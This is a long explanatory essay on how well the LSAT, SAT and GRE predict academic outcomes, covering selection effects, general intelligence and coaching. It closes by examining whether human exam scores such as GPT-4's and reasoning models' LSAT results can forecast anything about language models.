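In LSAC's 2025 study, 5.38 is the standard deviation of the schools' average LSAT scores, which range from 144.76 to 169.59. The summary charts present it as the standard deviation of students' scores, but a later table shows how it was calculated. Because it doesn't measure how widely students' scores vary within a school, it is the wrong quantity for the range-restriction formula.

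The mistake affects LSAC's argument that LSAT scores have no "ceiling effect", meaning that students have not bunched together at the top of the scale. LSAC concludes this because this figure has risen, but schools' averages can move apart while the students within each school become more alike. LSAC uses the same kind of figure to argue that undergraduate grades do have a ceiling effect. That conclusion is plausible for a different reason, which is that law students' average undergraduate grade rose from 3.34 in the 2016 study to 3.56 in the 2025 study, on a scale where straight A's earn 4.0. Over the same period, the raw correlation between undergraduate and law school grades fell from 0.27 to 0.24.

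According to LSAC, all the students in these studies took the LSAT before logic games were removed in August 2024, and next year's study will be the first to include anyone who took the new version. LSAC's earlier finding that removing the games barely changes the correlation is a good reason to expect similar results. But that finding came from reanalyzing old tests, and students now prepare for a different exam.

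### How selection can reverse a correlation

In LSAC's figures, applicants with higher LSAT scores tend to have higher undergraduate grades, with a correlation of 0.25. But among enrolled students the average correlation is −0.05, and at one school it is −0.50. Rejected applicants have LSAT scores and undergraduate grades too, so this comparison doesn't depend on guessing how they would have done in law school.

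Admission itself produces the change. Suppose 80 people apply to a law school, and call each person's LSAT score and grades either high or low:

| Applicants | High grades | Low grades |
|---|---|---|
| High LSAT | 25 | 15 |
| Low LSAT | 15 | 25 |

Of the 40 applicants with high LSAT scores, 25 have high grades, compared with 15 of the 40 with low scores. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the correlation between scores and grades is 0.25, the same as in LSAC's data.

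The school admits everyone who is high on at least one measure. It also takes 7 of the 25 applicants who are low on both, because of something else in their files. If everyone it admits enrolls, the class looks like this:

| Enrolled students | High grades | Low grades |
|---|---|---|
| High LSAT | 25 | 15 |
| Low LSAT | 15 | 7 |

Now 15 of the 22 students with low LSAT scores (68%) have high grades, compared with 25 of the 40 with high scores (63%, as before). The correlation has fallen to −0.06, although no one's grades or scores have changed. Most applicants with low scores needed high grades to get in, so admitted students with low scores are now slightly more likely to have high grades than those with high scores. If the school had rejected all 25 applicants with low scores and low grades, the correlation would be −0.38.

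Real applicants who are high on both measures also often choose a more selective school, which leaves fewer students in the top left corner of the table and lowers the correlation further.

Selection lowers the correlation between two predictors among enrolled students, so a researcher who uses that correlation will overestimate how well the two together predict outcomes among applicants. Kuncel and colleagues warn that this could have happened in their own estimates. They estimate that undergraduate grades correlate at 0.24 with GRE verbal scores and 0.18 with quantitative scores. If selection has made these correlations too low, undergraduate grades add less to the GRE than the rise from 0.46 to 0.53 suggests. They think the problem is probably small, because the correlations varied little across studies.

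A correlation between two abilities describes the group of people in which it was measured. Someone who studied only law students might conclude that LSAT scores are unrelated to college performance, which would be wrong for law school applicants.

### Finishing a graduate degree

GRE scores predict grades better than they predict completion. Only about 59% of students who enter American STEM doctoral programs finish, according to *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion* (Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues, 2018). If scores correlate with finishing at 0.14, as in Kuncel and colleagues' raw figures, about 66% of students who score one standard deviation above average would finish, compared with about 52% of those who score one standard deviation below. Feldon and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04, which would change those figures to about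 61% and 57%.

The averages combine fields with very different results. In Kuncel and colleagues' data, the raw correlation between quantitative scores and completion was 0.22 in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, but −0.07 in the life sciences. These values are imprecise because they come from only nine and six samples, respectively, but later studies fit the pattern to some extent. Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, found that quantitative scores predicted which students would drop out of two universities' chemistry programs. In computer engineering, the scores predicted this only for domestic students. Bridgeman works for ETS, and Cline used to work there.

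In the biomedical sciences, the results have mostly been negative. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* summarizes a study of 683 students by Moneta-Koehler and colleagues, who found that GRE scores did not predict graduation, passing the qualifying exam or publishing a first-authored paper. Petersen and colleagues studied 1,805 students from science and engineering more broadly and also found that GRE scores did not predict who would leave in the first year.

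The best-known dispute is about physics. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, studied about one in eight of the students who entered American physics PhD programs between 2000 and 2010, or nearly 4,000 students in 27 programs according to Equity in Graduate Education's *Virtual Journal Club*. Miller and colleagues concluded that the usual admissions criteria, including the GRE general and physics tests, fail to identify the students who will finish.

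Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, replied that Miller and colleagues' analysis was full of statistical errors. His main objection is that they studied only admitted students and compared them within groups of similarly ranked programs. Students admitted to a top program with mediocre GRE scores usually have some other strength, such as a strong research record, just as students admitted to Ivy-Plus colleges with low high school grades do. This makes the GRE look less useful than it is.

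The effect can be large enough to turn a correlation of zero into −0.47, as in an example Weissman gives. This happens, for instance, if two unrelated traits follow bell curves and a program admits the half of its applicants with the highest total. If the GRE measures one of those traits and both contribute equally to finishing, the slope relating GRE scores to completion will be 47% too low among admitted students. The usual correction for range restriction would not fix this, because it assumes that selection doesn't change the slope.

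Still, researchers have a reason to compare students within similar programs. If top programs have more money and better supervision, their students may finish more often for reasons that have nothing to do with their test scores. A researcher who ignores program rank would then attribute the programs' effect on completion to the GRE. Neither analysis is clearly right without data on how each program chose its students.

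Weissman's other main objection is that Miller and colleagues put several overlapping GRE scores into one model. The overlap makes it hard to separate the scores' effects, so each can look insignificant by itself even when they predict completion together. Weissman calculates that their combined effect is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in a sample of nearly 4,000, even a correlation of 0.07 is that far from zero. The GRE could therefore predict completion in these data, as Weissman argues, but not well enough to justify a strict cutoff, as Miller and colleagues argue.

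In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access"* (2020), Miller and colleagues stopped grouping programs by rank and instead gave each program its own completion rate in the model. They found about the same effect for the physics test. This answers the objection to their rank groups, but only partly answers the one about selection. With an average of nearly 150 students per program, the new model relies mostly on comparisons between students in the same program, all of whom got past the same admissions committee.

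A direct way to test whether GRE scores predict success is to admit students without looking at them. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a Vanderbilt University program that admitted students from underrepresented groups in the biomedical sciences this way. The students' scores ranged from the 1st percentile to the 91st, and the researchers found no association between the scores and success in the PhD.

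Feldon and colleagues cite this as a sign that range restriction might even make the GRE look better than it is, but the study is too small to support that. According to the summary in *Performance measures*, it had 28 students, and a study that size would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about five times in six. The design is right and would be worth repeating with several hundred students in physics or engineering, where there is more reason to expect a link.

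### The bar exam and practical work

LSAC's summary covers only first-year grades, and there is less evidence that LSAT scores predict passing the bar exam. AccessLex found a link at only 5 of 19 law schools, perhaps partly because passing, like returning to college, is a yes-or-no outcome. If the LSAT correlated with bar exam scores at 0.42, as it does with first-year grades, and 90% of a school's graduates passed, its correlation with passing would be only about 0.25. In a class of 100 graduates, a significance test would miss a correlation of that size about 30% of the time. This could explain some of the 14 schools where AccessLex found no link, but probably not most of them, so the LSAT may well predict bar results less strongly than it predicts grades.

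There is even less evidence for practical courses, such as clinics in which law students represent real clients under supervision. LSAC's correlations don't cover these courses, because students usually take them after the first year. For graduate students, the faculty ratings in Kuncel and colleagues' data include ratings of internships and of how well students counseled clients. But these are averaged with ratings of research ability and overall performance, so the raw correlations of 0.23 and 0.25 don't show whether GRE scores predict practical work about as well as they predict grades. The link with practical work could be much weaker.

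A test is more likely to predict work that closely resembles it. Bridgeman and Cline compared 217 students' GRE essay scores with writing they had done for their graduate courses, and found a relationship large enough to matter in practice. The LSAT has no task that resembles interviewing a client or negotiating a settlement.

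## Why do the tests predict at all?

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, even ones that look quite different. That is why a score on the SAT, which takes a little over two hours, can forecast a college average that covers four years of lab reports, essays and exams, many in subjects the SAT doesn't test.

### Positive correlations among abilities

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. Researchers have since found it in many populations and cultures, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which reviews the research on people before applying the same methods to AI models. Psychologists call it the positive manifold. The correlations in this table are invented, but they show what it looks like:

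| | Reading | Algebra | Number series | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Algebra | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Number series | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that a single dimension, which he called g for general intelligence, could account for correlations like these. Suppose that reading correlates with g at 0.8, algebra at 0.7, number series at 0.6 and mental rotation at 0.5. These figures are called loadings. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so reading and algebra correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The four loadings reproduce all six correlations in the table.

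A common measure of the pattern's strength is the share of the tests' variance captured by their first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much variance as possible. Here that share is 57%, compared with 25% for four unrelated tests. Krakauer puts the usual share for real sets of mental tests at 40–60%.

Real correlations are also less regular than these. Two math tests usually correlate more highly than their loadings on g imply, because they share something that reading tests lack. John Carroll, who surveyed decades of such studies in 1993, arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities such as spelling at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems (fluid ability) and acquired knowledge (crystallized ability).

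Some tasks are much better measures of g than others. In *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (2025), Cucina, Byle and Burtnick used data from Project TALENT, a 1960 study in which more than 300,000 American high school students took 59 tests. They calculated g from the 23 tests that didn't ask for general knowledge. Reading comprehension correlated with g at 0.84, introductory high school math at 0.77, abstract reasoning at 0.71 and memory for words at 0.57. Knowledge of fishing correlated at 0.14 and of hunting at 0.10. All 59 correlations were positive, and reading and math, the two subjects of the SAT, had some of the highest.

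Even weak correlations between individual tasks can produce a strong forecast, because both a test score and a grade average add up many tasks. If every task correlates with every other at ρ, the total over k test tasks correlates with the total over m college tasks at

r = ρ√(km) / √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.2, one test task correlates with one college task at 0.2, but the total score on ten test tasks correlates with the total on forty college tasks at 0.81. The correlation rises because adding scores mostly averages out whatever is peculiar to each task and leaves what the tasks share. The SAT's actual correlation with first-year grades is much lower, about 0.5 even after correction, because grades also depend on effort and because coursework differs from test questions in ways that this formula ignores.

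### How closely the SAT and the ACT track g

Carl Brigham developed the original SAT from Army intelligence tests. College Board has since maintained that the SAT measures reasoning ability, which it distinguishes from intelligence. Frey and Detterman (2004), in *Scholastic Assessment or g?*, tested that distinction with data from a national survey of young Americans that began in 1979. The participants had taken the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which the military uses to select recruits. Frey and Detterman calculated g (general intelligence) from the ten ASVAB tests and compared it with SAT scores for the 917 participants who had both. The correlation was 0.82, about as high as the correlations between different intelligence tests in the same data.

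Their second study used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns that requires almost no knowledge. Among 103 undergraduates at a private university, Raven's scores correlated with SAT scores at 0.48. The students' SAT scores averaged 1372 and varied only about half as much as those in the first study. Correcting for this restricted range raises the correlation to 0.72.

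*ACT and General Cognitive Ability* (Koenig, Frey and Detterman, 2008) reports similar results for the ACT, the SAT's main competitor. ACT scores correlated at 0.77 with g as measured by the ASVAB among 1,075 people in the 1979 survey, and at 0.61 with Raven's scores in a newer sample of 149.

The higher figures probably overstate how well the SAT and the ACT measure reasoning. The ASVAB largely tests what people have learned, as Frey and Detterman acknowledge, and so does the SAT. Someone who went to a good high school will do better on both, so part of the 0.82 may come from schooling. The correlations with Raven's avoid most of this problem but come from small samples, and the one for the SAT depends heavily on the correction. Students' verbal SAT scores added almost nothing to the prediction of their Raven's scores beyond what their math scores predicted.

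The SAT has changed several times since the people in the 1979 survey took it. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* (Frey, 2019) reports that later studies found correlations between the SAT and intelligence of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the sample and the measure of intelligence. Even the low end of that range is higher than the SAT's raw correlation with college grades.

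### Does g account for the prediction?

The SAT correlates with g, and g predicts grades. Coyle and Pillow (2008), in *SAT and ACT Predict College GPA After Removing g*, tested whether the SAT and ACT predict grades only because they measure g. They used data from 161 students at one university and 8,984 people from a national survey that began in 1997. They estimated g from other tests, including the ASVAB, and split each SAT or ACT score into a part that g accounts for and a remainder. If the tests predicted only through g, the remainder would be unrelated to college grades.

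The remainder did predict grades. A difference of one standard deviation in the remainder went with a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations in grades, almost as much as for g (Coyle, 2018, *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*).

About three fifths of the correlation between scores and grades comes through g, because g makes up more of the score than the remainder does. Scores on the two tests correlated with g at 0.84 on average in Coyle and Pillow's models. If the whole score has a standard deviation of 1, the remainder has one of √(1 − 0.84²), or 0.54. With g and the remainder each correlating with grades at about 0.30, the correlation between scores and grades should be about 0.84 × 0.30 + 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, close to the 0.43 that Coyle reports.

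The other two fifths are harder to explain. Burgoyne, Stec and colleagues (2023), in *The ACT Predicts Academic Performance*, studied 182 students taking introductory psychology at Michigan State University. They measured g with four short tests and found that ACT scores still predicted final exam results in psychology after accounting for g. About three fifths of the ACT's prediction was again due to g. The researchers tested whether conscientiousness, openness, self-control, grit, interest in the course, motivation or prior knowledge of psychology explained the remainder, and none did.

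Burgoyne and colleagues suggest other possible explanations. Students from well-funded high schools may have learned to study more effectively, or have more money for tutors and less need for a job. Students also have strong reasons to try hard on the ACT and on college exams, but little reason to try on a psychologist's test whose results they will never see. ACT scores may therefore partly measure how well people perform when the result matters. With only 182 students, the study could easily have missed small effects of the traits it did measure.

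Coyle favors an explanation based on specific math and verbal abilities. In a study of 160,670 students, he and his colleagues removed g (general intelligence) from SAT scores and found that students whose math was stronger than their g implied earned higher grades in science and engineering and lower grades in the humanities. Students whose verbal scores were stronger than their g implied showed the reverse. Coyle's explanation is that time spent on math leaves less time for reading. Part of the reversal is probably an artifact of the method, because subtracting what a student's math and verbal scores have in common tends to leave a positive remainder in one and a negative remainder in the other.

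The best evidence on the other side comes from a study by Cucina and colleagues of 35,446 college graduates who had taken part in Project TALENT. The graduates' g correlated with their college grades at 0.32, or 0.41 after correction, and most of the 59 tests added almost nothing once g was known. The clearest exception was a grammar test, which asked students to identify the function of words in a sentence. Cucina and colleagues conclude that admissions tests predict mainly because they measure g. However, the study had no SAT or ACT scores, the students reported their own grades, and the tests were from 1960.

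The two sides also mean somewhat different things by g. Cucina and colleagues calculated it partly from SAT-like tests of algebra, punctuation and English usage. When they added the general-knowledge tests, including the ones on hunting and fishing, g's correlation with college grades fell from 0.32 to 0.27, although the two versions of g correlated at 0.92. Of the 12 ASVAB tests in Coyle's research, four are about cars, electronics, mechanics and workshop tools. A g calculated from such tests may miss some academic ability, which would then be counted in the part of the SAT score that g doesn't explain.

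So g accounts for most of the prediction, but it is too strong to say that g accounts for all of it. A college can make forecasts without knowing how much of the rest is academic skill, schooling or effort, as long as these factors are related in its applicants the way they were in earlier students.

### Why do abilities correlate?

Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistic, which summarizes a table of correlations, and g as a cause, which would explain them. Few researchers doubt the statistic. The correlations have at least five possible explanations, which can all be partly true.

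**A common cause.** Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy they bring to every task. Later versions of this theory replace mental energy with the speed or efficiency of the brain, or with one network in it. On these theories, anything that makes the brain work better should help with both reading and algebra, because a person uses the same brain for both. This explanation also requires that people have had roughly similar practice. If one child did nothing but algebra and another nothing but reading, their test scores would mostly reflect how they had spent their time. Schools make practice somewhat more similar by having everyone spend a limited number of hours on the same few subjects.

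Krakauer cites a finding that g calculated from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with g calculated from another, as we would expect if both measured the same thing. But researchers have had little success finding a single elementary process behind g. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) tested 169 adolescents on working memory (holding information in mind while using it), processing speed and the ability to learn associations between things. Each predicted part of g that the other two did not. All three could still share an underlying cause, such as some property of the brain.

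Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between tasks don't require a general cause. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, unrelated processes and that each task draws on some of them, so two tasks correlate when they share processes. If all processes matter equally, the correlation is the number of processes the two tasks share divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each one uses.

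Suppose reading uses a random 64% of all the processes and algebra a random 49%. They will share about 0.64 × 0.49, or 31%, of the processes. Dividing this overlap by √(0.64 × 0.49) gives a correlation of 0.56, as in the table above. If number series uses 36% and mental rotation 25%, the model reproduces the rest of the table too. The same correlations therefore fit both a theory in which g causes all of them and Thomson's theory, in which g causes none, so factor analysis of that table can't tell the two theories apart. Thomson's theory depends on different tasks reusing parts of the same brain.

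Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops because they help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a math textbook, and a child who is good at math finds it easier to follow a science article. In a simplified version of their model, each skill's final level equals the child's own limit for that skill plus a fraction M of the other skill's final level. Even if the limits for reading and math are unrelated, the final skills correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), which is 0.47 when M is a quarter.

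This explanation depends on a child's skills developing side by side for years, and on learning in one subject helping with others. That help has to outweigh the competition for time that Coyle describes. If an hour of math improved only math and took an hour away from reading, students who gained more in math would tend to gain less in reading.

**Shared executive processes.** Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that tasks overlap systematically, because most difficult ones require people to keep several things in mind, ignore distractions and switch between steps. A student may know the algebra a problem requires and still fail because she loses track halfway through. These executive processes are a bottleneck, so a weakness in them lowers performance on almost every task, while a weakness in picturing shapes affects only some. The explanation depends on the narrow limits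 of human attention and working memory. Kaufman and colleagues' results partly fit it. Working memory contributed to g, but so did learning associations, which is not usually considered an executive process.

**Shared schooling and home advantages.** A child whose parents read to her, who eats well and who goes to a good school will probably do better in every subject. Each person has one childhood, so the same home and often the same school shape all of a student's skills. This must account for some of the correlations, but it is unlikely to account for all of them. According to Frey, the SAT still predicts college grades when researchers hold family background constant, as it did in the comparisons that Rothstein collected. Krakauer also cites evidence of a general factor in mice, where schooling presumably can't be the cause.

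All five explanations lead to the same forecast for an ordinary applicant, but they lead to different forecasts when someone improves at one task by itself. If children's skills help each other grow, teaching a child to read better should eventually improve her math. But if a common cause produces the correlations, practicing one kind of question should raise only the score on that kind.

### Coaching

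Students who pay for test preparation are trying to raise one score quickly. If that worked well, a high score might mean only that the student had bought a course, and a college could infer little from it about the student's other skills.

Companies that sell courses have a financial stake in the view that coaching works, and they can point to students whose scores rose afterward. But students who retake a test are older, have usually learned more math and know what to expect, so many would have improved without coaching. Controlled studies compare coached students with similar students who were not coached, and credit coaching only with the difference in their gains. Frey concludes from this research, which includes a 1999 study by Donald Powers and Donald Rock, that the gains from coaching are modest at best. However, Powers and Rock studied an older version of the SAT, and Frey has a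 professional stake in the view that the SAT measures intelligence.

The size of the gains matters because coaching adds differences in scores that may be unrelated to how students will do in college. Suppose SAT scores have a standard deviation of 200 points and correlate with grades at 0.51. Half of the students, chosen without regard to ability, take a course that raises their scores by 40 points and teaches them nothing else. The correlation falls by only about half a percent. If the course raised scores by 300 points, the correlation would fall by a fifth, to 0.41, and a college that didn't know who had taken it would tend to overestimate the coached students.

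Because the effects of coaching are small, a student with a 1400 is probably much better at reading and math than a student with a 1000, whether or not either took a course. Coaching could still be unfair, since a gain of 40 points can decide whether a particular student gets in.

Years of better teaching might raise scores substantially, but would probably raise college grades as well, so the scores would still predict grades. A student can't memorize the answers to every question that might come up, so to gain several hundred points she has to get better at reading and algebra. She will still have those skills in college.

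## What must be true for a score to forecast, and does it hold for a language model?

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a table of the model's results on exams written for people. Most of the scores came with a percentile, which showed the share of human test-takers GPT-4 had beaten. LSAT scores predict law school grades, so it would be reasonable to expect a human applicant with GPT-4's score to do well in law school. A reader might infer the same about GPT-4.

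### What AI models have scored

The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, with percentiles among human test-takers in parentheses.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Reading and Writing | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT Math | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE verbal | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE quantitative | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
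| GRE writing | 4 out of 6 (54th) | 4 out of 6 (54th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on published past exams and practice exams, with some solved examples before each multiple-choice question. The model then wrote an explanation and chose an answer. OpenAI refined this procedure on one exam of each kind, then ran a second exam once for the reported score. Hired graders marked the essays.

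The scores are approximate. For the GRE, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 33 right out of 40 became 163. ETS's conversion also accounts for how hard the questions were. OpenAI found text from 39% of the LSAT questions in GPT-4's training data, but leaving those questions out would have raised the LSAT score to 169.

Meta reported results on the same three tests in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its largest model answered 81% of LSAT questions correctly, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These differences are within the margin of error. All three models scored between 162 and 167 on the verbal and quantitative parts of the GRE.

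Those may be the latest SAT and GRE scores from a major developer, and it is unclear whether developers still report such scores regularly. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, mentions "human exams", but its results table covers math and programming contests and AI benchmarks. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy estimated in *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* that o1 scored in the 98th or 99th percentile on the LSAT.

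The best recent LSAT results come from an outside researcher. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Ku gave them the April 2025 LSAT, which LSAC released after the stated end of every model's training data, and 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

| Model | Correct out of 77, April 2025 | Older questions correct |
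|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 43 | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 41 | 63.2% |

GPT-5 made one mistake and still got a perfect LSAT score of 180. The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1.

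Scores from different reports are easy to compare wrongly. GPT-4's 163 comes from a version of the LSAT that still had logic games, while the April 2025 test had none. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o got 87.0% on SAT Math, slightly below GPT-4's 87.5%. But GPT-4's figure is its scaled score of 700 divided by 800, while GPT-4o's is the share of questions it answered correctly. The SAT Math scale starts at 200, so dividing by 800 would give 25% to a student who got every question wrong.

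### How the forecast works

Suppose a tested skill and an untested skill correlate at 0.6 across a group of people. Linear regression then predicts that a person who scores two standard deviations above the group's mean on the tested skill will score 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the untested one. Actual scores vary around that forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 95% of people with this tested score will fall between 0.4 standard deviations below the mean and 2.8 above it on the untested skill.

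If the correlation were 0, the score wouldn't change the forecast. The best guess would be the group's mean, with a 95% range from about 2 standard deviations below it to 2 above. That is still a forecast of a kind, because it treats the test-taker as a typical member of the group. But if nobody knows which group the test-taker belongs to, there is no mean to use as the guess and no standard deviation from which to calculate a range.

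It is easy to do this calculation for GPT-4. The 88th percentile is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With LSAC's corrected correlation of 0.60, a score there forecasts first-year law grades about 0.7 standard deviations above those of the average applicant. The forecast depends on six conditions:

| Condition | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| The test-taker belongs to the reference population | No, and there is no agreed population of models to replace it |
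| The questions measure the same ability in the test-taker as in that population | Open, with reasons for doubt |
| Untested skills rise and fall with the tested ones | Open; GPT-4's own results are very uneven |
| The score does not come from practice on such questions alone | Open for most models, because developers disclose little about training |
| The score lies where researchers have observed the relation, and below the ceiling | Yes for GPT-4, no for the best recent models on the LSAT |
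| The later outcome draws on the same things as the test | In part |

### Belonging to the reference population

GPT-4 scored higher than about 88% of the people who take the LSAT, and that is a fair comparison of scores. But forecasting its grades from its score requires assuming that scores and grades are related for GPT-4 as they are for law school applicants.

Applicants who score 163 on the LSAT share many traits that the test doesn't measure. Nearly all of them have finished college, and they can remember last week's class and notice when they are lost. They differ somewhat in these traits, but not enough to make the forecast useless. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about professional exams. People take medical board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass usually comes with years of training that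 the exam only samples, while a model can pass without any of that training.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving human tests to a model with giving the SAT to young children. The children would get scores, but the College Board designed the test for older teenagers, so a seven-year-old's low score would do little to predict how she will do in college.

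One could instead treat a model as a member of a population of models, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what that population is. A single public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many are modified copies of a few originals, and some are only for writing code. Researchers also disagree on whether a model counts as one individual. Some treat it as a population, because it can give different answers to the same question and its answers change when a user tells it to play a character. New models appear so quickly that a sample collected one year may not represent the next year's models.

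### Measuring the same thing

*Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) treats GPT-4's SAT, GRE and LSAT percentiles as evidence of its reading comprehension. This assumes that a correct answer indicates the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists have a standard way to write the assumption down. The score X on a question or a section depends on the underlying ability:

X = a + b · ability + error

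Here a is the score that a test-taker of average ability would get, if ability has a mean of zero. The loading, b, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess.

Suppose that for people a is 50, b is 10, and ability is measured in standard deviations. Ignoring the error, a score of 70 corresponds to an ability of +2. Suppose that for models b is also 10, but a is 60 because they have read far more background material than any student. The same 70 would then correspond to an ability of +1. If b were 0 for models, we could not infer anything about their ability from a 70.

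Measurement invariance means that this doesn't happen. The psychologist William Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues give his definition as follows:

F(X | ability = y, group) = F(X | ability = y)

F is the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same ability must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. This is demanding because a, b and the spread of the errors must all match across groups. A weaker version requires only b to match, which is enough to compare differences within each group but not to compare a model's score with a person's.

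The condition may not hold for models. The SAT is timed, so students' scores depend partly on how fast they work and how tired they get. Ku gave the models each question by itself, even when several were about the same reading passage. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* notes that the bar exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for GPT-4, because it retains so much of its training text. Much of the exam's difficulty for people lies in remembering the law. This advantage matters less on the SAT and LSAT, which require little specialized knowledge.

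The language of the prompt can also affect a model's score. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested 24 models on the math section of South Korea's college entrance exam. Some of the smaller models scored up to 10 points higher with English prompts than with Korean ones. The math was the same, so for those models the score partly measured their command of Korean.

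Some of Ku's results support the idea that the LSAT measures a kind of reasoning in models. Shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference, so the models weren't relying on the position of the right answer. Turning off written working in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly in Logical Reasoning, where working through an argument should help. But they still got about nine in ten answers right, so most of the questions didn't require written working.

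None of this settles whether a and b match, which takes a direct comparison of how questions behave in the two groups.

### Untested skills

An SAT score can forecast more than other SAT scores because people who are good at the tested skills tend to be good at untested ones too. The reason may be a common cause in the brain, shared schooling, or skills that help each other grow. These explanations don't obviously apply to a language model, which a company trains once on an enormous amount of text. But they have a rough counterpart, because a larger model with better training data may improve at many skills at once.

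GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT Math, in the 89th percentile, but got 5 of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice math contest for students in tenth grade and below. Each question has five options, so random guessing would do as well on average. Leaving every question blank would have earned a higher score, because the contest gives partial credit for blanks. Students who enter the contest are better at math than most, which helps explain GPT-4's low percentile (between the 6th and the 12th) but not a score equal to guessing. A high school student with a 700 on SAT Math would probably do better on the AMC 10.

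Other gaps are less surprising, because people's scores are uneven too. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on GRE verbal questions and the 54th on the essays. If the two scores correlated at 0.6 in people, those in the 99th percentile on the verbal section would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the essays, and their essay scores would have a spread of 0.8 standard deviations. The 54th percentile is 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 20 of these people would score that low or lower. One gap of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model's skills are unrelated.

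Comparing different models can also easily make performance look uneven. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) contrasts GPT-4's high SAT and LSAT scores with ChatGPT's very low scores on China's college entrance exam in every subject but English. The contrast may reflect a weaker model or the language of the exam. By late 2025, GPT-5 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, was getting perfect scores on the Korean math exam with prompts in Korean.

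OpenAI's o1 beat experts with doctorates on a set of science questions. OpenAI said this does not make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

Whether the condition holds depends on the pattern across many models. If models that do better on the LSAT also tend to write better contracts, the score helps forecast how well a model will write contracts, even though each model has odd gaps.

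### Practice on the test alone

A student who raises her SAT score by several hundred points has usually become better at reading and math, because she can't practice on a million questions. A developer can train a model on as many questions as it can buy or generate, so the same score gain may come with much less improvement on other tasks than it would for a student.

OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams in its GPT-4 report. It also tested the model before the final stage of training, which uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model's behavior. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before that stage and 74.0% after it, so the scores came mostly from general training on text. But that text can include a lot of test-preparation material, and the developer may not know how much.

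Leaked questions can also inflate a score. Meta estimated that overlap with the training data added about 16 points to its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions that includes the SAT and LSAT. That estimate is shaky because it rests on the 2% of questions that Meta considered clean.

Even if a model hasn't seen the test questions, its training can favor the skills a test measures. According to Ku, developers now train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct final answers. This is easiest when a problem has one checkable answer, like an LSAT question, and harder for tasks like choosing a good settlement offer. If this training helps less with work that has no checkable answer, test scores will rise faster than the skills lawyers need.

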